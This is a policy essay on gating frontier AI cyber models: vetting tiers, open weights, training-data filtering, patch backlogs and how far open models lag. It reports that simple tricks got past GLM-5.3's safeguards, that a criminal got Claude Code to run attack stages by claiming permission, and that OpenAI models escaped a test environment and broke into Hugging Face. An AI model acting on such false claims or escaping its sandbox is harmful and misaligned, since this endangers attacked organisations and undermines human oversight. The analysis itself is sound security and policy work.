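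The government, itself a customer, has had mixed motives too. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter essay from May, recounts why the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House feared misuse, but it also told Anthropic that the company didn't have enough computing power to serve that many organisations without slowing the government's own use.

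Someone could accept all of this and still want access restricted. Published standards and appeals would limit the power of whoever controls access, while releasing the model openly removes that power by giving the model to everyone, including thieves, and nobody can reverse the release. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Truthout, a left-wing outlet, doubts that open weights would spread power much, because the same companies would still own the strongest systems and the infrastructure. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

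### A gate on one model among many

The second argument, which doesn't depend on any view about power, is that a gate delays attackers only if they can't get the same work done elsewhere. Rival or open-weight models can soon do that work, and from then on the gate slows only defenders, so the developer should drop it.

Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and signed the July letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he points out that a developer's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, not from the model itself. Revoking access therefore stops only customers, and he thinks the attackers people worry about never were customers. That goes too far, since the Chinese group that attacked about thirty targets in late 2025 used a commercially available model. But attackers also use open-weight models.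 In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

The weak point is the premise that another model can do the same work, which must be true on the day the developer drops the gate. The newsletter essay suggests as a rough guide that the gate gains time if Mythos is ten times better than the best open model at finding flaws, but is mostly symbolic if Mythos is one and a half times better. NIST published a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. On a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. At the time of that test, the American gates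 were still restricting access to capabilities that K3 lacked.

The argument that gates are pointless also can't justify releasing the weights of the first open model that matches Mythos. That release would itself make every gate on a Mythos-class model almost pointless, permanently.

### Rivals as a check on gatekeepers

Competition might also protect users, because a developer that overcharges customers or turns them away for no good reason will lose them to a rival if they can switch. So a market with several strong developers and some open-weight models will hold prices down and limit any one developer's control over access, perhaps faster than an appeals body could.

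Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* cites the browser market as a precedent. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95% of it, but its share fell to 55% within a few years of Firefox's arrival. In AI, the clearest sign of competition so far is price. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Spanish-language newspaper report, lists Moonshot's own price for Kimi K3's successor as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million generated, a third less than K3's. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125. If the booking-software company's audit sent 20 million tokens and generated 2 million, it would cost $750 with Mythos Preview and $60 with Kimi. The models aren't equally good, but the cheaper one may well be enough to find a missing check in ordinary web code.

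But competition has to be protected. Ravneet Kaur of the Competition Commission of India has warned of customers being locked into one supplier's products, price discrimination and opaque partnerships, according to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*. She thinks fair competition also depends on who can get data, computing power and skilled people.

The more serious objection is that competition rewards early release. A developer that spends another month testing its filters may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the second developer's model then helps a thief copy the clinics' letters, the patients bear the loss and can't punish anyone by switching. Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of leading AI companies who were worried about this pressure organised another, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. It asked the US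 government to back an international effort to slow development before competition made joint restraint impossible.

Competition has also helped rejected applicants less than the argument predicts. OpenAI's broad programme may have pushed Anthropic to open its own to applications in October. But the two companies now have similar requirements, so a testing firm that fails one company's security requirements may also fail the other's and be left with models it can download.

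### Repairing systems, whoever holds the models

The Stimson Center proposes spending on defences. It argues that attackers will get capable models whatever the gatekeepers do, and that what they can achieve depends on how many flaws remain unfixed and how much damage each one allows. Because money and political attention are limited, it says they should go first to patching, secure design and basic controls.

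In the clinic example, faster patching means that all 300 clinics install the update the same evening. With secure design, the booking software would show a letter only if the code explicitly allowed that patient to see it, so a forgotten check would lock people out instead of letting them in. A basic control, such as a limit on how many letters one account can open in an hour, would stop the twenty-line script after the first few letters, even if nobody had found the flaw. The Stimson Center similarly recommends detecting attacks by unusual behaviour, which works without knowing the vulnerability.

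A better model doesn't strengthen defences by itself. Mythos finds flaws quickly, but the people who patch software already can't keep up with the reports they get. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's budget for 2027, although the June executive order gives the agency the job of helping rural hospitals and local utilities. Under Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in use of the model but donated only $4 million to open-source security groups.

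Few people dispute that these measures work, but they are slow. A software company can add a missing check in a day, but rebuilding an old system so that it denies access by default may take years, and some clinics will keep running the old version even after that. If a new model reaches attackers within months, the defences won't be ready. That is a reason to restrict access to the model as well, to give people time to make repairs.

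The Stimson Center also overstates how much restriction and repair compete for the same money. If Anthropic dismissed its reviewers, their salaries wouldn't go to the clinics. Political attention is scarcer than money, and a Congress that spends the year arguing over export controls may never restore CISA's budget.

### China as a reason for fewer limits

Some people want fewer limits because they want the United States to outpace China. Krikorian writes that the United States is betting on controlling AI while China is betting on spreading it, and suggests that the country whose technology spreads furthest may shape AI's future. The Stimson Center warns that poorer countries are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and that the United States will lose influence if it doesn't offer open models of its own.

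This argument is about national power, and it applies to cybersecurity only under three further assumptions. The first is that limits are what hold American developers back, although chips, money and talent matter at least as much. The second is that an American lead makes clinics safer, although clinics in Ohio and Jakarta need the same patch. The third is that releasing American models openly helps Americans more than it helps China, although anyone in Beijing can download the weights too. Someone who cares about the American lead could equally conclude that the best models should stay at home, which is roughly what the Commerce Department tried in June.

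This approach also assumes that China will keep releasing its models without limits, which looked doubtful by November. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities. China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and models it considers "world-leading" could face limits on use abroad. The draft would also restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The proposals were still open for public comment.

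China also still supports spreading AI widely. At the World Internet Conference in early November, Premier Li Qiang praised open source as a way to share AI's benefits with the world, and ministers from 20 countries, including Iran, Kazakhstan and Zambia, agreed to work together on it. Beijing seems to want other countries to use Chinese models while it keeps the most dangerous abilities for itself. Washington could accept a similar policy, so the AI race gives neither government much reason to drop its limits on hacking.

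Rivalry with China could leave defenders with less choice. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, objects to companies that ask the government to shut foreign open models out of the American market "and then call the result competition". It wants governments to label and evaluate the models instead.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

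Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. During that training, the company saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general training data and to a set of security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding work.

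It then measured the difference on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

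| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had added 57 points and the removal cut fewer than 10, so the released model is still far better at writing exploits than the one it replaced. Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but can't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. Understanding how a program manages memory is much of what it takes to break one. The Kimi result suggests that filtering works a little for hacking, a question Casper and colleagues had left open.

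Filtering training data still has an advantage over other safeguards in open models. A user can delete a separate filter or train away refusals, but has to teach the model any skill it never learned. In this case that might not be very hard, because write-ups of old exploits are public and the model can already program well. Its other safeguards were weak. According to Colville, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro refused none of its cybersecurity questions on safety grounds. K3's safeguards hadn't stopped British and American government testers from using it for attacks either.

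Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Few developers have published such a limit, and others could copy it. But the limit rises every time OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, whether or not anyone has patched the flaws that model can find. It also treats subscription access and downloadable weights as equally public. Anyone can subscribe to Fable 5, but its filters block most cyber work, whereas a thief who downloads K3.1 Pro can use all its capabilities.

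One developer's restraint doesn't bind the others. On Moonshot's test, someone who wanted the best open model for writing exploits would choose DeepSeek's. But the ranking depends on the test. Artificial Analysis put K3.1 Pro ahead of every other open-weight model on its own cybersecurity benchmarks. An 81% score on one test also doesn't measure general skill. On another test, ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

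### Openness as independence

Many people outside the United States want open models because they want control over the AI they use, whether or not those models are the best at hacking. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, published the case for this in October. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), a post by a lawyer based in Argentina, presents openness as a path to long-term independence and argues that it can give people more agency over AI. Mozilla compares hosted AI to renting from a landlord who can change the terms at any time. The June shutdown is the best evidence for this view. A hospital in Buenos Aires that checked its systems with Fable 5 lost the model because of an order from a government its patients can't vote out. It would have kept the model if it had been running downloaded weights. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*,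 a December article in the Journal of Democracy, makes a similar case for activists who live under authoritarian governments.

Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, critics question how independent their users are. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that if Europe adopts these models uncritically, it will only have exchanged one dependency for another. The new dependency would be less severe, because nobody can take back a copy that a hospital already has, though the hospital could lose access to the next version. Alibaba's decision not to release the weights of its flagship model is awkward for countries that build on its Qwen models, such as Singapore.

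Users also have to trust weights that they can't fully inspect. Researchers at Cohere Labs found that a recent Qwen model running on their own machines tried to send a short line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Other security companies reproduced this and thought it was more likely an accident in training than a deliberate back door. A clinic that runs a downloaded model to keep its code private should still block the machine's outgoing connections.

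Running the model is expensive as well. K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for an ordinary computer, so a small company would probably pay somebody to host it. The company would then depend on a provider again, though it could choose which one. Moonshot also has some say over these hosts, because its licence requires any business that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement.

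### What can be combined with trusted access

Most of this position is compatible with vetting. Patching, secure design and basic controls help no matter who has the models, and vetting that delays attackers gives people more time to put these defences in place. Competition between gatekeepers also helps, particularly if an applicant refused by one can submit the same documents to another. Someone worried about concentrated power can ask for published rules and appeals without asking for open weights.

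Developers could turn the argument that gates become pointless into a rule for when to open them. They could test how well the best open-weight model does each kind of blocked work, and stop blocking whatever it already does well. Anthropic already aims for something close to this with Fable 5's filter, which is meant to block only what other widely available models can't do. Applied strictly, the rule would let lone bug hunters do more every few months without applying again.

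Developers can also give organisations time to fix vulnerabilities before releasing a model openly. Before the Chinese developer Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Such warnings reach only the organisations the developer thinks to check, so the booking-software company would probably not have received one, though it would have had access to the model once the weights were published.

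Trusted access can't work if a developer publishes the strongest model's weights on the day the model is ready. Nobody would apply for access to a model they could download, and the flaws it could find would still be unpatched.

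## Can vetting tell defenders from attackers?

Even when a developer keeps its strongest weights private, trusted access protects people only if vetting lets in defenders and keeps out most attackers. The first disagreement is over whether vetting can do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and the officials who review applications assume they can judge applicants well enough from documents and security controls. People who would rather rely on competition doubt it, and expect the checks to burden honest users more than thieves. The question also matters to those who want published rules, because a clear rule about certificates is little use if certificates don't predict who will misuse a model.

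### What the documents prove

Vetting can establish who an applicant is, where they work, what they have done and how well they protect their accounts. For example, a passport ties the account to a real person, and a credit in the CVE catalogue shows that somebody at a testing firm once found a security flaw.

None of this shows what the person will do with the next flaw they find. The researcher who found the missing check in the clinics' booking software could report it, sell it or use it to copy patients' letters, and checking her passport wouldn't reveal which she would do. Her record is better evidence because it shows what she did with earlier flaws, but it includes only those she chose to report. It also wouldn't show whether she has since run into debt, which might give her a reason to sell the next one.

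Identity checks deter some people. A thief who has handed over a real passport knows the police can get the name. That matters much less to someone using another person's documents, or to a group working for a government that won't prosecute it.

Max Justicz, who co-founded a robotics company and looks for software flaws as a hobby, joined OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier by uploading a photo of his driving licence. According to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, he then used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine code in which he had found a flaw years before. Within two hours, the model found another flaw, which could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Justicz reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code and patched the flaw. Light vetting worked well here, since a stricter programme might have turned a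 hobbyist away, but OpenAI couldn't have known from his driving licence that he would report what he found.

### What Anthropic's October test measured

When Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, it published results showing how differently the model behaves in two of them. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages under realistic constraints. The benchmark has 10 challenges, and the model made five attempts at each, for 50 trials per level of access. Help Net Security reports the results:

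| Level of access | Trials the filters blocked | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No trusted access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The filters do what Anthropic intends. Someone with an ordinary account got no completed operations, while someone with Red Team Access got one in about two-thirds of trials. In the other 16 Red Team trials, the model failed without any filter stopping it. At the Defense tier, the filters let through only four trials. All four succeeded, but they could have come from the same challenge, since the model tried each challenge five times.

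The test measures what each tier allows, not how often vetting goes wrong. Nobody applied for access or showed any documents. Anthropic ran the same challenges under each tier's safeguards, so the table would look the same even if every member of the Red Team tier were a criminal. The test also doesn't show how often the filters stop harmless work, because every trial was a simulated attack.

OpenAI's similar test, which has the same limitation, measures how often a model completes advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access, 2.0% for the same model with Daybreak Blue, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red. Wrongly approving an attacker is therefore much more dangerous for Daybreak Red, which would help him with nearly all such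 requests, than for Daybreak Blue, which would give him little extra help with them.

### Ten thousand invented applicants

Neither company appears to have published the error rate of its vetting, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and the screening refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It would refuse 90 attackers and admit 10, and it would also refuse 495 of the 9,900 honest applicants. About 85% of the 585 people refused would be honest.

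The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attackers admitted | Honest people refused | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 495 | 85% |
| Screening stops 99% of attackers | 1 | 495 | 83% |
| Screening wrongly refuses 1% of honest people | 10 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 applicants are malicious, not 100 | 100 | 450 | 33% |

Better detection of attackers cuts the number who get in by nine-tenths but hardly changes the share of refused applicants who are honest. That share is high because honest applicants far outnumber attackers, and even a small error rate means hundreds of them are wrongly refused. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and it would be unfair for OpenAI to turn a person away just because Anthropic had.

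A company can't easily improve one rate without worsening the other. If it demands an accreditation from every testing firm, it will stop more impostors but also refuse more small firms.

Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days. If every attempt had the same odds regardless of earlier ones, 27 of the 100 attackers would get in within three tries, and only about one honest person would still be refused. But attempts aren't independent, because an honest tester without a certificate will fail for the same reason each time, and a forger can learn which document to improve.

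The example also leaves out attackers who never apply. The security firm Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August and saw mentions of open-weight models rise sharply, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). If skilled criminals mostly download their models, even good vetting will catch few of them. But attackers who pass vetting could still do great harm, because one upper-tier account can look for flaws all day.

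### Blocked work and the fight over data

Mistakes in vetting and filtering also hurt defenders. When OpenAI split its programme into two tiers in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Defenders can be blocked even while responding to an attack. During the summer, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and code. A security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said the people responding to the attack couldn't use frontier models for the work.

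Users who pass the checks still have some requests refused. Anthropic warns approved members that its filters may block work their tier allows. OpenAI had vetted the users of its earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test. Security researchers complained, and OpenAI trained the next version to refuse less.

Justicz thinks OpenAI went the other way with Daybreak Blue. He told TechCrunch that the company had recently "nerfed" the tier, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. He had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploitable flaws. OpenAI may have had a good reason, because almost anyone can upload a photo of a driving licence. When a check establishes so little, the company has to rely more on its filters, which also restrict members who would have been willing to prove more about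 themselves.

A different dispute began in late October over data from personal accounts. Daybreak members must turn on a stricter security setting, which also keeps their conversations out of OpenAI's training data. Even so, OpenAI then told members by email that it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models from 29 November. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that business and enterprise customers were exempt.

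Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) points out that these sessions can contain clients' code and unpatched flaws. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't allow that material into a training set. Some members also feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with them.

OpenAI sent a second email promising personal users a way to opt out. Its safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse and would not train on defenders' work (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). That is hard to reconcile with the first email, which said the purpose was to improve OpenAI's models, "including" its safeguards against misuse. Even with the opt-out, OpenAI may use sessions that its safety checks flag. Infobae found no explanation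 of how long the company would keep the material or whether people would read it.

The first email also announced that, from 20 November, individuals could no longer use Daybreak Blue through the API, the connection that lets a customer's own software use the model. They could keep using it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or move to a business account. For a bug hunter working alone, a business account means more paperwork, but it would exempt her from the data change.

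### Stolen, shared and resold access

Even perfect vetting of applicants wouldn't stop other people from gaining access. In April, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group used previously leaked information to guess where the model was, Fortune (2026) wrote. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. It had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but the group apparently got in without going through any of them.

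Criminals also steal and resell access to ordinary accounts. Researchers at Check Point reported that one operation collected almost 3,000 working keys and logins for AI services from more than 1,700 computers in about seven weeks (ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*). Researchers at Okta, a company that sells login systems, found a service reselling Claude access to 881 users (The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026)).

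Those accounts had no special permissions, but the thefts show why Anthropic limits keys in its programme. A key that expires after seven days, stolen at the start of that seven-week operation, would not have worked for the last six weeks.

Wrongly refusing defenders can make the resale problem worse. Okta's researchers list access restrictions among the reasons people might use resale services. The operator of such a service can read every prompt, so a defender who turned to one after being refused would show clients' code to a stranger.

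### Checking what people do

The alternative is to judge users by their conduct, as Anthropic already does on a large scale. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) examines 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Conduct is direct evidence of whether a user is a defender or an attacker, which documents can only suggest, and judging by it lets a newcomer without certificates earn trust.

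But monitoring often comes too late. The developer has many chances to notice a thief who uses a model to break into a network over several days, but a thief who pastes in the booking software's code and asks for flaws may need only one ordinary-looking answer. He can then copy the letters without using the model again. Monitoring also requires the kind of records that Daybreak members objected to handing over, and a thief who broke into those records could find other people's unpatched flaws in them.

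**Proof of authority.** Developers could ask for proof that the user has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI and Anthropic already require such permission, but they appear to rely mostly on the user's word. ETN reports that a criminal working with a ransomware group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against at least six organisations. When the model refused, he claimed to have permission, and it then carried out stages of the attack. Training a model to stay within the agreed scope, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, doesn't solve this problem, because the user defines the scope.

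A technical check would be harder to fool. Anthropic already requires customers who use Claude through some cloud services to run a command proving that they administer the cloud account. It could ask for similar proof from the target's owner. Before the testing firm attacked a client's website, the client would publish a code from Anthropic on the site, and the model would attack only sites displaying that code. Someone who stole the firm's login then couldn't use the model to attack the clinics.

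However, he could install the booking software on his own computer, truthfully prove that he owns the computer, and develop the exploit there. Requiring proof of authority therefore works well against attacks that the model carries out itself, but poorly against research on software that anyone can copy. It would also hinder some defenders, because a team analysing malware from an attack has no permission from the person who wrote it.

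**Reporting flaws to the maker.** A commenter in an online forum proposed that whenever a model finds a flaw in software with a public security contact, it should make sure the maker is told. The model could email the maker or ask the user for evidence that they had reported the flaw. The model's developer wouldn't have to guess anyone's intentions, because the booking company would get a report whether the researcher or the thief pasted in the code.

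The thief would still have some time, because the company has to write a patch and 300 clinics have to install it. He might also remove the names from the code so that the model couldn't tell whose it was. Honest users could object too, since a tester may owe her client confidentiality and a bug hunter could lose her bounty if the model's email arrives before hers. Models also make mistakes, so maintainers who can't keep up with genuine reports would have to sort through false ones. Waiting a few days and having a person check each report before it goes out would meet some of these objections but give the thief more time.

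Conduct checks still need some identity check, because otherwise a person whose account Anthropic bans can open another the same day. A reasonable scheme might ask little of people when they first seek access, as OpenAI did of Justicz, and require more proof when they ask the model to attack a live system.

### The figures that would settle it

OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Readers can learn little about the vetting from that figure without knowing how many people applied, how many OpenAI refused and how many later misused their access. Both companies could publish these figures for each tier, along with how long they took to notice each case of misuse. They could also compare the rates of confirmed misuse among vetted and ordinary accounts, though they would have to allow for vetted users doing more work that looks dangerous.

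Those figures won't include misuse that nobody notices. To find out how many attackers get through, a company could pay outsiders to submit convincing false applications. An independent reviewer could re-examine a random sample of refusals to estimate how many were wrong, and do the same for requests from approved members that the filters blocked.

If most of the false applicants got in, the critics would be largely right about identity checks, and the money would be better spent on monitoring. If few got in, and the reviewer overturned few refusals, the case for vetting would be strong, provided that attackers didn't go elsewhere. The companies can't tell from their own records whether attackers did, so police and the firms that investigate break-ins would have to count how many used a trusted account, an ordinary account or a downloaded model.

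## Does early access get software fixed before attackers catch up?

Even if vetting admits only honest users, restricting a model to them makes sense only if they fix enough software before attackers get an equally capable one. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it warned that defending the world's systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

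Fixing a software flaw takes four steps: finding it, confirming it, writing a patch and installing the patch everywhere. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the other three steps.

### From 134,500 flaws to 9,300 patches

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have so far been rated high or critical in severity.

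The partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic collected the numbers in a survey. Only 33 organisations supplied data, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Glasswing had grown to about 200 partners in June, so roughly one in six answered. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, CNA reports. Assuming the other partners did nearly as well gives about that figure, but partners with good results may have been more willing to answer.

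Punto Informatico reports that more than 9,300 patches had been released by early October, but doesn't specify which flaws they fix. Assuming each patch fixes one flaw, about 7% of all the flaws had a patch if the figure covers every severity, or about 28% of the serious ones if it covers only those. Companies usually fix serious flaws first, so the share of serious flaws with a patch is probably well above 7%.

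Anthropic's work on open-source software shows more clearly where fixes are delayed. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers and had another 827 left to report. Maintainers had fixed 75. A fix took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

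The first bottleneck was checking the candidate flaws. In June VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its existing pace. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic therefore began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all of its reports.

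Software maintainers still have to read those reports. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices. Of 34 reports about it, he decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, with nine left to assess. Even if all nine are valid, the share that holds up will be far below the 91% in May, when human reviewers had checked the findings first.

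On 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of its 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Patrick Garrity, who counted them in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), calls the numbers damning. They are poor, but the 217 leaves out some of Glasswing's fixes. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic also rarely updates the ledger, and Garrity found 442 CVE entries credited to the company, about twice the number marked as fixed.

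Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a programme that got flaws fixed before attackers found them would produce the same low number.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Outsiders can now go through the ledger line by line, as Garrity did, but they have no such ledger for the partners' 129,000 flaws, which make up nearly all of the total.

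### Why Firefox got its patches

Mozilla is the best case for early access. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the 271 fixes it shipped in April. Over the whole month, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But Mozilla pays people to work on Firefox, owns the code, and can send updates straight to users. A volunteer who maintains a small library may get equally good reports but have nobody else to fix the bugs.

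Money and ready-made patches can help maintainers fix flaws. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August to secure open-source software. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings from its work with GPT-6 Cyber, each with a proposed patch, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Maintainers still have to test these patches, but that is usually quicker than writing their own.

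OpenAI's other counts for GPT-6 Cyber cover flaws found and exploited, but not how many were fixed. Its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla rated them as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of which were previously unknown.

The Firefox result is discouraging because it came about half a year after Mozilla's huge clean-up in April. GPT-6 Cyber probably finds flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and programmers have probably added new ones since. Defenders who fix everything one model can find may have to start again when a better model appears.

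The answer depends heavily on whether defenders ever run out of flaws to fix. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers then at Oxford, argued in 2019 that rising investment in cyberattack and defence would help attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, attackers can usually find something the defender missed, but once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed most of what an attacker could find. Early access is an attempt to get defenders through the first stage before attackers have the same tools. Firefox doesn't seem to be past that stage yet, even though it has had far more attention than most software.

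### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would match Mythos in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In August, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a strong candidate to match it, after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers also ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari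 (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Open models had reached that point quickly. But when British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 the same 41 flaws in July, it did not take full control of the program with any of them. The most capable models did so with 20 on average (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

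Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of a free rival, and ExploitBench covers only one piece of software. A broader measure fits Anthropic's forecast better. The research group Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its index of hacking ability (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview.

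The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. It also warned that it couldn't predict from this result whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. The ExploitBench scores suggest that open models soon did so on one important skill.

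The shortest estimate of open models' lag comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. In December he found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Most of the open models he examined were two to six months behind, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. But Raschka measured general ability, and Moonshot had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%, well below the 32.1% of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had announced almost three months earlier. K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking is therefore probably longer than 64 days.

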